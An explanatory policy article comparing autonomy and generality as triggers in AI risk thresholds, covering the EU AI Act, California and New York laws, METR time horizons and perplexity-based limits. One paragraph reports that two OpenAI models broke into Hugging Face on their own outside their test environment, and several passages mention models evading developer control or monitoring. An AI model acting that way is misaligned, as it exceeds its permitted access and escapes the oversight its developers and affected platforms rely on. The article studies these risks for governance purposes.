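# Autonomy and Generality as Separate Measures in AI Risk Thresholds

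## What autonomy, generality and a risk threshold are

In AI policy, a risk threshold is a stated condition that triggers legal duties or company safeguards when an AI system meets it. Many thresholds that governments and AI companies have written since 2023 depend on how capable a model is across a wide range of tasks. How independently a system acts is a separate property that some thresholds mention but many do not. People who work on AI governance disagree about how much it should count.

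Driverless taxis and chatbots show the difference between autonomy and generality. Waymo's taxis completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Staff monitor the cars remotely and may help in unusual situations, but the software handles the rest of the trip, and driving is all it can do. A plain chatbot of the sort OpenAI released in 2022 can translate a letter, give advice on a lease or write a short program, but it produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and a person has to carry out whatever it suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score the taxi higher on autonomy and the chatbot higher on generality.

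### Generality

Generality is the range of tasks that a system can perform competently. In the definition that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, a task counts towards generality only if the system "reaches a target performance threshold" on it, so a system's measured generality depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. A model may look very general when the threshold is an unskilled adult's performance but much narrower when it is a professional's.

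Breadth is also different from depth. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays one board game better than almost any human and does nothing else. It is therefore a narrow system, meaning one that is competent at a single task or a small family of related tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes DeepMind's scheme as grading depth, breadth and autonomy on three separate scales.

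General-purpose AI is at the broad end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as models and systems that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The EU AI Act has a legal category, the general-purpose AI model, for models with significant generality. Neither term means artificial general intelligence, as the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), states explicitly. That edition adds that a model can qualify even if it handles only one kind of data, such as text. It also warns that narrow AI can be highly relevant to safety, though the report is about general-purpose AI.

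### Agents, and three senses of autonomy

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment to pursue a goal, usually through tools, which are software functions for tasks such as running code or sending messages. There is no standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents at length. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition, so a closely supervised system would not count as an agent. The broader definition above allows any amount of supervision, which then has to be determined for each system.

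Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval. That sentence still hides three different things.

The first is autonomous capability, meaning what a system could do unaided if allowed to. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken.

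Permitted autonomy is how far the developer or deployer lets a system act without human involvement. Waymo, for example, had very different permissions in two places in August 2026. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego*, reported that the company had received final approval to start its driverless service in that city. AFP (2026), in *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, reported that it was preparing to test there with specialist drivers at the wheel. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, base a governance scheme at the oil company ExxonMobil on the distinction between capability and permission, with five levels for what an agent can do and another five for what it may do. They compare the agent to an employee who is able to do a job but still has to get a signature first.

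Observed autonomy is how independently a system acts in actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

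Comparing Anthropic's 45 minutes with METR's five hours doesn't show that people use only a fraction of what the model can do. METR's figure is the time a human would need for the task, while Anthropic's is elapsed time, a difference Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest runs lengthened smoothly over those months and did not jump with each new model, which suggests that habit and trust were part of what changed.

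Published definitions of autonomy tend to use one of the three senses without saying which. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as a capacity to act without external direction or control, which is closest to autonomous capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which designers intend an agent to run without user involvement. The designers choose that extent, so this definition belongs with permission. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product, so Anthropic can only observe it. Researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether autonomy rose last year.

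An agent's capability, its permitted autonomy and its observed autonomy can differ in either direction. Zheng and colleagues sensibly advise capping an agent's permission at the level of its capability, but a careless deployer can still switch on a weak system and leave it unsupervised. Observed autonomy can fall short of what the user has permitted, for instance when Claude Code stops to ask a question it didn't have to ask. It can also exceed what the rules intend if the person who is supposed to approve each step clicks "yes" without reading.

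### Skill, tools and the power to act

Autonomy is easy to confuse with capability, meaning how well a system does its tasks, and with the power to act, meaning which tools and permissions the system has and what those tools can reach.

Feng and colleagues use two examples to separate autonomy from the power to act. In the first, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums with nobody watching. It has high autonomy but can do almost nothing to affect the world. In the second, an agent has many tools but keeps stopping to ask the user for feedback, so it has much more power to act and less autonomy.

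Papers use different terms for this second property. Feng and colleagues call it "agency". In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) the nearest term is "action space", the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach, while "agency" means the capacity to act purposefully towards goals. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy and agency as independent axes with five levels each, so a designer can in principle combine any level of one with any level of the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "efficacy", which also covers where an agent's actions take effect, something the lists of tools leave out. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades and one that executes them may have the same knowledge of markets, but only the second can lose a client's money by itself. On the efficacy scale, an agent with a small set of actions in the physical world scores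 as high as one with a larger effect that must work through human intermediaries.

This matters for thresholds because harm plausibly depends on the combination of autonomy and generality. The unattended calculator has a high autonomy score but poses little danger. A threshold on autonomy therefore needs to account for what the system can reach, just as a threshold on capability needs to account for what people will let the system do.

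### The kinds of threshold in use

The phrase "risk threshold" itself has a broad and a narrow sense. Broadly it covers any condition that triggers duties or safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reserve it for limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. "Estimated-risk threshold" is a safer name for that narrower kind, which is one of four:

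- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. The EU AI Act sets a line at $10^{25}$, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set one at $10^{26}$.
- Measured capability is what a model can do in tests. Companies use it in their safety frameworks, the published policies that link model capabilities to required safeguards.
- Estimated risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours.
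- Use or setting is where a system operates, for what purpose, and how many people it reaches.

Koessler and colleagues described compute as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a somewhat better proxy for risk. Moving from compute to capability to risk, the measures get closer to what people care about but harder to obtain. They recommended using compute as an initial filter and capability as the main trigger, because estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

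Autonomy has no settled place in this scheme. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2024 covered autonomous capability as one more thing to test for, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Permitted autonomy would fit more naturally under use or setting, since the same model can have a lot of it in one product and none in another.

Experts show some support for going beyond compute and capability. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in autumn 2024. On a scale from −2 to 2, the statement that different thresholds should use different metrics scored 1.13, while the statement that some should use training compute scored only 0.28. In a parallel public consultation with 45 participants, 14 mentioned deployment context and user reach, and 11 mentioned autonomy. This is weak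 evidence that anyone was thinking about what a system is permitted to do, because the consultation was small and self-selected, and the examples given under autonomy, such as a system that can replicate itself, were mostly about what a system could do.

### Three ways to run the two properties together

A rule can use generality as a stand-in for autonomy. For example, a regulator worried about systems that act without supervision might set a threshold on general capability, on the theory that the most capable models will also be the most independent. This rule works only as well as the two properties correlate. Agent testing has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues complain that evaluators rely mainly on capability benchmarks, which record whether the agent finished the task but give little information about how much human involvement it needed. A rule can also use autonomy as a stand-in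 for generality, by treating every unsupervised system as if it were a powerful general one.

A rule can also count autonomy only after generality has been established. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, in effect work this way. They cover only "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems, so a driverless taxi is excluded however autonomous it is. For the systems that are covered, companies may base their thresholds on capabilities, deployment contexts or other risk factors, which could include autonomy.

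A rule can also require both in a single criterion. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes levels of AI with minimum scores for each property, from 0.6 for autonomy and 0.3 for generality at the lowest level to 1 for both at the highest. A system that scores 1 for autonomy but 0.2 for generality does not reach even the lowest level. Even work that otherwise separates the two properties can combine them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel characterise AI agents as acting "across multiple domains, with limited external control", which requires both generality and autonomy.

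We write $a$ for a system's autonomy and $g$ for its generality, and an asterisk marks the level the rule sets. In this notation, we can describe the two systems from the opening as follows.

| Form of the rule | Driverless taxi (high $a$, low $g$) | Plain chatbot (low $a$, high $g$) |
|---|---|---|
| Generality as a stand-in: $g \ge g^*$ | Outside | Inside |
| Generality first, then autonomy: $g \ge g^*$ brings basic duties, $a \ge a^*$ adds more | Outside | Inside, basic duties only |
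| Both in one criterion: $g \ge g^*$ and $a \ge a^*$ | Outside | Outside |
| Two separate thresholds, each with its own duties | Inside for autonomy | Inside for generality |

The taxi falls outside all three of the combined forms, but this may be deliberate. A legislature may leave taxis out of an AI law because a transport regulator already deals with them. We can test whether a rule conflates the two properties by changing one while holding the other fixed. For example, we could put a safety driver back in the taxi, or let the chatbot's underlying model run overnight without approvals. If nobody's duties change, the rule doesn't respond to permitted autonomy, regardless of how its preamble describes it.

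There are four competing views on how thresholds should treat autonomy and generality. The first is to keep general capability as the main trigger. The second is to score autonomy and generality separately. The third is to apply thresholds to deployments rather than models, on the grounds that autonomy is a permission someone sets at deployment. The fourth is to replace both broad properties with specific dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can measure autonomy apart from capability, whether autonomy and generality vary independently in real systems, which narrow but highly autonomous systems current thresholds leave out, and how much harm such systems can do.

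## The case for thresholds built on general capability

The EU, California and New York all make generality the first test in their laws on advanced AI. If a system does not count as general, the later tests do not apply, however independently it acts. Supporters of this design can accept that autonomy carries risks and still hold that general capability is the best single trigger available. They argue that it should cover most systems that could do serious damage by themselves, and that regulators can apply it before a model is deployed.

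### Why start from generality

A model that can do many things can also do many kinds of harm, including some that nobody thought to list. People writing a rule for medical-diagnosis software can list the main ways a diagnosis goes wrong, but they couldn't do the same for a model that both drafts contracts and repairs server code. The European Commission faced a version of this problem when it tried to define what makes a model general. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call a precise list of the necessary capabilities and tasks "not feasible" and use a measure of scale instead.

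Breadth also makes it hard for a developer to predict how much autonomy a model will have. Other companies build general-purpose models into their own products, so one model may power both a customer-service chatbot whose answers a person checks and a coding agent that runs all night. Setting the threshold on the model means assuming that some deployer will let it act without approval. That assumption is cautious but reasonable when a deployer can switch off approvals in a settings menu.

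Training compute, the usual stand-in for general capability, has the practical advantage that developers know it early. A company has to reserve chips before a large training run begins, so it can estimate the total in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until there is a model to test. A common rule of thumb for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text needs about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Raising the parameters to 100 billion, with the same text, brings the total to about $10^{25}$. The EU uses both figures as thresholds, and a developer can do this arithmetic before buying any electricity.

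A single number is also easy to enforce. The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" because many companies, some of them small, have to work out whether the law applies to them. A regulator scoring autonomy would first have to decide which tasks to set, which tools to provide and how much human help to allow. Two competent evaluators could easily give the same model different scores.

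Finally, supporters can argue that a separate threshold for autonomy would be largely redundant, because autonomy tends to increase with capability. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict how well AI agents would perform from compute or from a common factor across benchmarks, which assumes some link between general capability and agent performance. All of this evidence concerns autonomous capability, so it gives no reason to think that permitted autonomy, which a deployer chooses, rises with general capability.

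An incident from summer 2026 partly supports the argument. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. If these were OpenAI's usual kind of large, broadly capable model, a law based on generality already covered them without an autonomy threshold. But this coverage did not ensure that regulators noticed the break-in. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

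### The EU AI Act, step by step

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can do many different kinds of task well, and can be integrated by other companies into a variety of products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market. It has no criterion for how independently a model acts.

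The Act's separate definition of an AI system, quoted in the European Commission's FAQ, does include the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". But the phrase sets no minimum level, so it does little to distinguish a supervised system from an unsupervised one.

A company cannot tell from a phrase like "significant generality" whether its model qualifies, so in July 2025 the Commission added an indicative numerical test. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and the model can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

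The draft guidelines had set the threshold at $10^{22}$, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised it after concluding that academics and non-profits had trained the smaller models among its examples only for research. In July 2025 the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models even at the higher level of compute, and another 126 that might exceed it.

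The test is only indicative, and a model can defy it in both directions. One that falls short of $10^{23}$ FLOP still counts if it is in fact broadly competent, and one that passes is out of scope if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission gives a series of examples, most of them models with $10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, ten times the line:

| What the $10^{24}$ FLOP model does | Does it meet the indicative test? | Outcome if it can do nothing else |
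|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes, it generates text | Out of scope |
| Reads text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | Out of scope |
| Sharpens or repairs images | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Out of scope |
| Generates music with sung lyrics | Yes, lyrics count as speech | Out of scope |
| Plays chess or video games | No | Out of scope |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | Out of scope |

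The game-playing model is the relevant example for autonomy, because it may take thousands of actions toward a goal without anyone approving them. The Commission does not discuss this autonomy because it does not affect whether the model counts as general-purpose. Connecting a similar model to machinery or a bank account would not change its classification either, provided that its competence stayed narrow. Other rules might then apply, including the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

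The EU AI Act requires providers of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and follow a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it ties to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and cyberattack.

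The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. A provider whose estimate is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total during and after training.

A provider can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. The guidelines don't apply this rule to autonomy, but a company's promise that a human would approve every action its model took seems to be a safeguard, so it should not exempt the model. The approvals could still help the company meet its duties once the model was classified.

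The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, lists seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the number of registered users. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". In its published answers on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

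But the EU considers a model's autonomy only if the model is already general-purpose. *Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the classification procedure to "a general-purpose AI model". Suppose a broadly competent model took $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, half the amount that triggers the presumption, and was unusually good at running long tasks unaided. The Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk, and its autonomy could be the deciding reason. The Commission could not designate a game-playing model trained with the same compute, even if that model were more autonomous.

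Point (e) is also vague about which kind of autonomy it means. Autonomy appears there among "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", so it is most naturally read as autonomous capability, though the mention of tools also brings in what the model can access. The point sets no minimum score. The annex is much more definite about market reach, presuming a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

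Designation under Annex XIII is the main way a model's autonomy could change its legal class, but the Commission does not appear to have designated any model so far. In February 2026 it gave lower priority to work on the designation criteria, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Enforcement has started in other areas. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

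Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider must consider autonomous capabilities and agentic use when managing that risk, and the EU's code of practice sets out specific measures for doing so. A developer of a large general model may therefore have to address autonomy, even though autonomy did not bring the model within the law.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also considers generality first and compute second, but sets a higher compute threshold. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, used more than $10^{26}$ operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing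 a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law includes autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a frontier model that materially contributes, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by committing, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

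Those words make autonomy a condition of some harms, but they do not extend the law to any more systems. A narrow trading program that acted without supervision would still fall outside it because it isn't a foundation model. The condition can also exclude conduct by a model that the law does cover. If a person closely directed a frontier model through each stage of a cyberattack, the attack would not meet the part of the definition on unsupervised conduct.

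New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined frontier models mainly by compute and training cost and did not mention generality. Its definition of critical harm covered cases where a model "acts with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The 2026 amendments adopted California's approach, which starts from foundation models and treats unsupervised conduct as one form of catastrophic risk. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

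### The objection that compute is a poor proxy

The Commission concedes the most common objection, calling training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in its guidelines. It uses compute anyway, mostly for practical reasons. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission considers it the most suitable approach "at present" but says it may change its mind as technology develops. It is looking for other criteria that small companies could also apply without much trouble, and mentions benchmarks as one possibility.

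Critics say the threshold errs in both directions. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which follows the Act, warns that the $10^{25}$ threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, although the law is meant to single out the most advanced. The code of practice's drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. The Act lets the Commission move the threshold, so this error is fairly easy to correct.

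Capable models that stay below the threshold are a harder problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws then in preparation relied on the assumption that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were by then turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation on each question at the time of use. A threshold on training compute doesn't count that computation.

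Caputo's diagnosis fits OpenAI's record up to late 2025 rather well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) interpreted the company's published figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. On this reading, nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, which weakens the suggestion that it was hitting a wall more than it weakens the warning about relying on pretraining.

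The EU rule is less exposed to the problem than a strict pretraining limit would be. The Act refers to cumulative training compute, and the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the first large run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so reinforcement learning should count. The Commission could also address the problem well by designating strong models trained with little compute, but it is not using that power.

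The Commission argues persuasively that a compute threshold is easy to administer. That supports using compute as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, with closer tests of capability for models above the threshold. It doesn't show that compute measures autonomy. Even if the Commission replaced FLOP with a perfect measure of general capability, a model would get the same score whether it ran under supervision or alone.

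### Perplexity as a yardstick for the frontier

In late 2026 the argument over proxies moved from compute to perplexity, a measure closer to what a model has learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

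Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. An evaluator takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the average loss $L$ and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

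OpenAI's test text is internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity falls from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2 in that last range.

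OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

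For supporters of general thresholds, perplexity has a clear advantage over compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, its compute falls by 90%, but its loss, from which perplexity is calculated, stays the same. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment that thezvi quotes, thought perplexity much better than compute for this reason. Perplexity also requires no list of dangerous tasks, but that makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

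Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises the other two: a company can shift the number by changing its training mix or the test format, and a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies also test on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values.

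The figures oaoage reproduces from Kaplan's reply show how much reinforcement learning can add. The last column gives Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.90, GPT-4.5 would have violated the agreement and o3 would not have, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

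Perplexity is an even weaker measure of independent action than of capability. In the test, the model reads a fixed text and predicts the next token. It has no goal, uses no tools and never has to recover from its own mistake 40 steps into a task. The test also takes place before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write working code. Step-by-step reasoning, which helps models with long tasks, does not lower the score either, as overfeed.news notes. The software writer O’Shei (2026) objected in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential that lets software use an online service).

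A defender could reply that better pretraining makes later training more effective, so loss is still an early warning of autonomous capability. That is probably true, but the gap between GPT-4o and o1 shows that the warning is imprecise. Loss also gives no information about how much autonomy a model is permitted. A model has the same pretraining loss whether it answers one question in a chat window or works overnight with access to a company's servers.

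Pachocki's proposal addresses human control by requiring a company to show that it can monitor its models before it goes past a limit and trains stronger ones, but a general score would still trigger that duty. Kaplan shares the worry that AI might come to improve itself without human oversight, but prefers several measures to one. According to oaoage, they would cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already begun to report on oversight separately. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a measure of how well people can oversee and intervene in the actions of the company's AI agents.

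## The case for scoring autonomy and generality separately

Using a single score for general capability assumes that breadth, skill and independence rise together. Supporters of separate scores think this hides differences that regulators need to see. For example, a driverless taxi can hit a pedestrian, whereas a plain chatbot can be asked about nerve agents. Supporters propose scoring each property on its own scale and then deciding how the scores should trigger duties. Researchers have made decent progress on the scales, but the rule for combining them has had much less scrutiny, even though it can determine whether a narrow, autonomous system triggers any duties.

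### Capability, generality and control

The argument predates the current generation of language models. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) complained that many views of intelligence "conflate different levels of generality, capability and control". They asked whether a system could be very capable but narrow, or very general with little control over its environment, and proposed a way to measure each factor.

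Their method comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that scores test-takers by taking the difficulty of each question into account. An evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty $h$, records the agent's success rate $S(h)$ at each level, and plots one against the other. The curve normally starts high and falls as the tasks get harder. Capability is the area under it:

$$\text{capability} = \int S(h)\,dh$$

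The area has an advantage over an average score because it does not fall when an evaluator adds impossible tasks to the test. In one example, a simple learning agent has an average success rate of 0.28 and an area of 3.32. If the evaluator added a thousand impossible tasks, the average would drop towards zero even though the agent was as good as before, while the area would stay at 3.32.

Generality is the steepness of the curve that plots an agent's success rate against task difficulty. For example, two agents can both have an area of 5 under their curves. One solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, so its curve drops vertically at 5. The other's success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 0 to zero at difficulty 10. The second agent can do some harder tasks, but it fails a fifth of the tasks at difficulty 2. The first is more general in the sense that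 it has no gaps among the easy tasks.

This differs from the generality that legislators have in mind. Burden and Hernández-Orallo concede that steepness doesn't capture performance across very different kinds of problem. If every task in the test is a chess position, a chess program with a steep curve counts as highly general. To measure breadth, an evaluator would have to put tasks from chess, contract law and server repair into the same test and rank all of them by difficulty.

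They illustrate control with an agent that moves around a grid, looking for a goal and trying not to fall into pits. For a given grid,

$$\text{control} = H_{\max} - H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the states the agent is likely to visit, a measure of how widely its visits spread, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest value that entropy can take. On a grid of 16 cells, an agent that wanders evenly over all of them has an entropy of $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, the maximum, so its control is zero. An agent that always walks the same five cells to the goal has an entropy of about 2.3 bits and a control of about 1.7.

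"Control" here means predictable, deliberate action. It is distinct from autonomy, since nobody is directing either the wanderer or the walker. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control makes an agent safer, because an agent that keeps to its route falls into fewer pits, whereas people who propose autonomy thresholds expect risk to rise with autonomy. Their argument covers only grids that the agent usually solves, and they add that deliberate action is not reassuring if the agent's aims are bad. A regulator therefore couldn't relabel their third measure, control, as autonomy. The paper supports separate scores in a more basic way, by showing, at least in a toy world, that one average can hide several properties and that each of them can be scored.

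Burden and Hernández-Orallo called the factors "heavily decoupled" but "not entirely orthogonal". For example, an agent that gains power over its environment may find new options that make it more capable, and one that specialises may have less computing power left for other tasks. Separate scores can still be useful when they are correlated, just as doctors record both height and weight even though taller people tend to be heavier.

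### Autonomy as a scale of its own

In *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) gave autonomy a scale, which Burden and Hernández-Orallo had not done. Their main table classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "No AI": Emerging (about as good as an unskilled human), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Generality has two values, narrow and general. In September 2023 they classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as Superhuman Narrow AI.

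A second table covers autonomy, which they describe as a style of interaction between people and AI. Its last column gives the capability level at which they thought each style was likely to work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates small parts of it | Competent Narrow AI |
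| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the human gives guidance or feedback | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may want to switch the software off to teach a learner, take a driving test or enjoy driving. Their autonomy scale therefore measures how much autonomy people permit a system, while their capability levels deliberately rate its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

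A model's capability level suggests how much autonomy people could reasonably give it, but not how much they have given it. Morris and colleagues associate autonomy Level 1 with people losing their skills, Level 2 with people trusting AI too much, and Level 5 with misalignment and the concentration of power. A regulator who knew only the model's capability would not know which of these risks to prepare for.

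Morris and colleagues' autonomy table lists no narrow system that could make Level 5 autonomy workable, yet they say that a fully self-driving car would probably be a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI, meaning Exceptional or Superhuman at its one job. Such a car seems about as autonomous as a machine can be. They may have left out narrow systems because Level 5 autonomy also requires an AI to act in line with human wishes and know when to consult people. Even so, a regulator who used the table as a checklist would look for full autonomy only among very general systems, and so would conflate autonomy with generality, which the separate scale was meant to prevent.

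Generality is in some ways the less developed measure. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. Later European work on measuring generality addresses similar questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind levels, still found that existing tests did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities as a first step.

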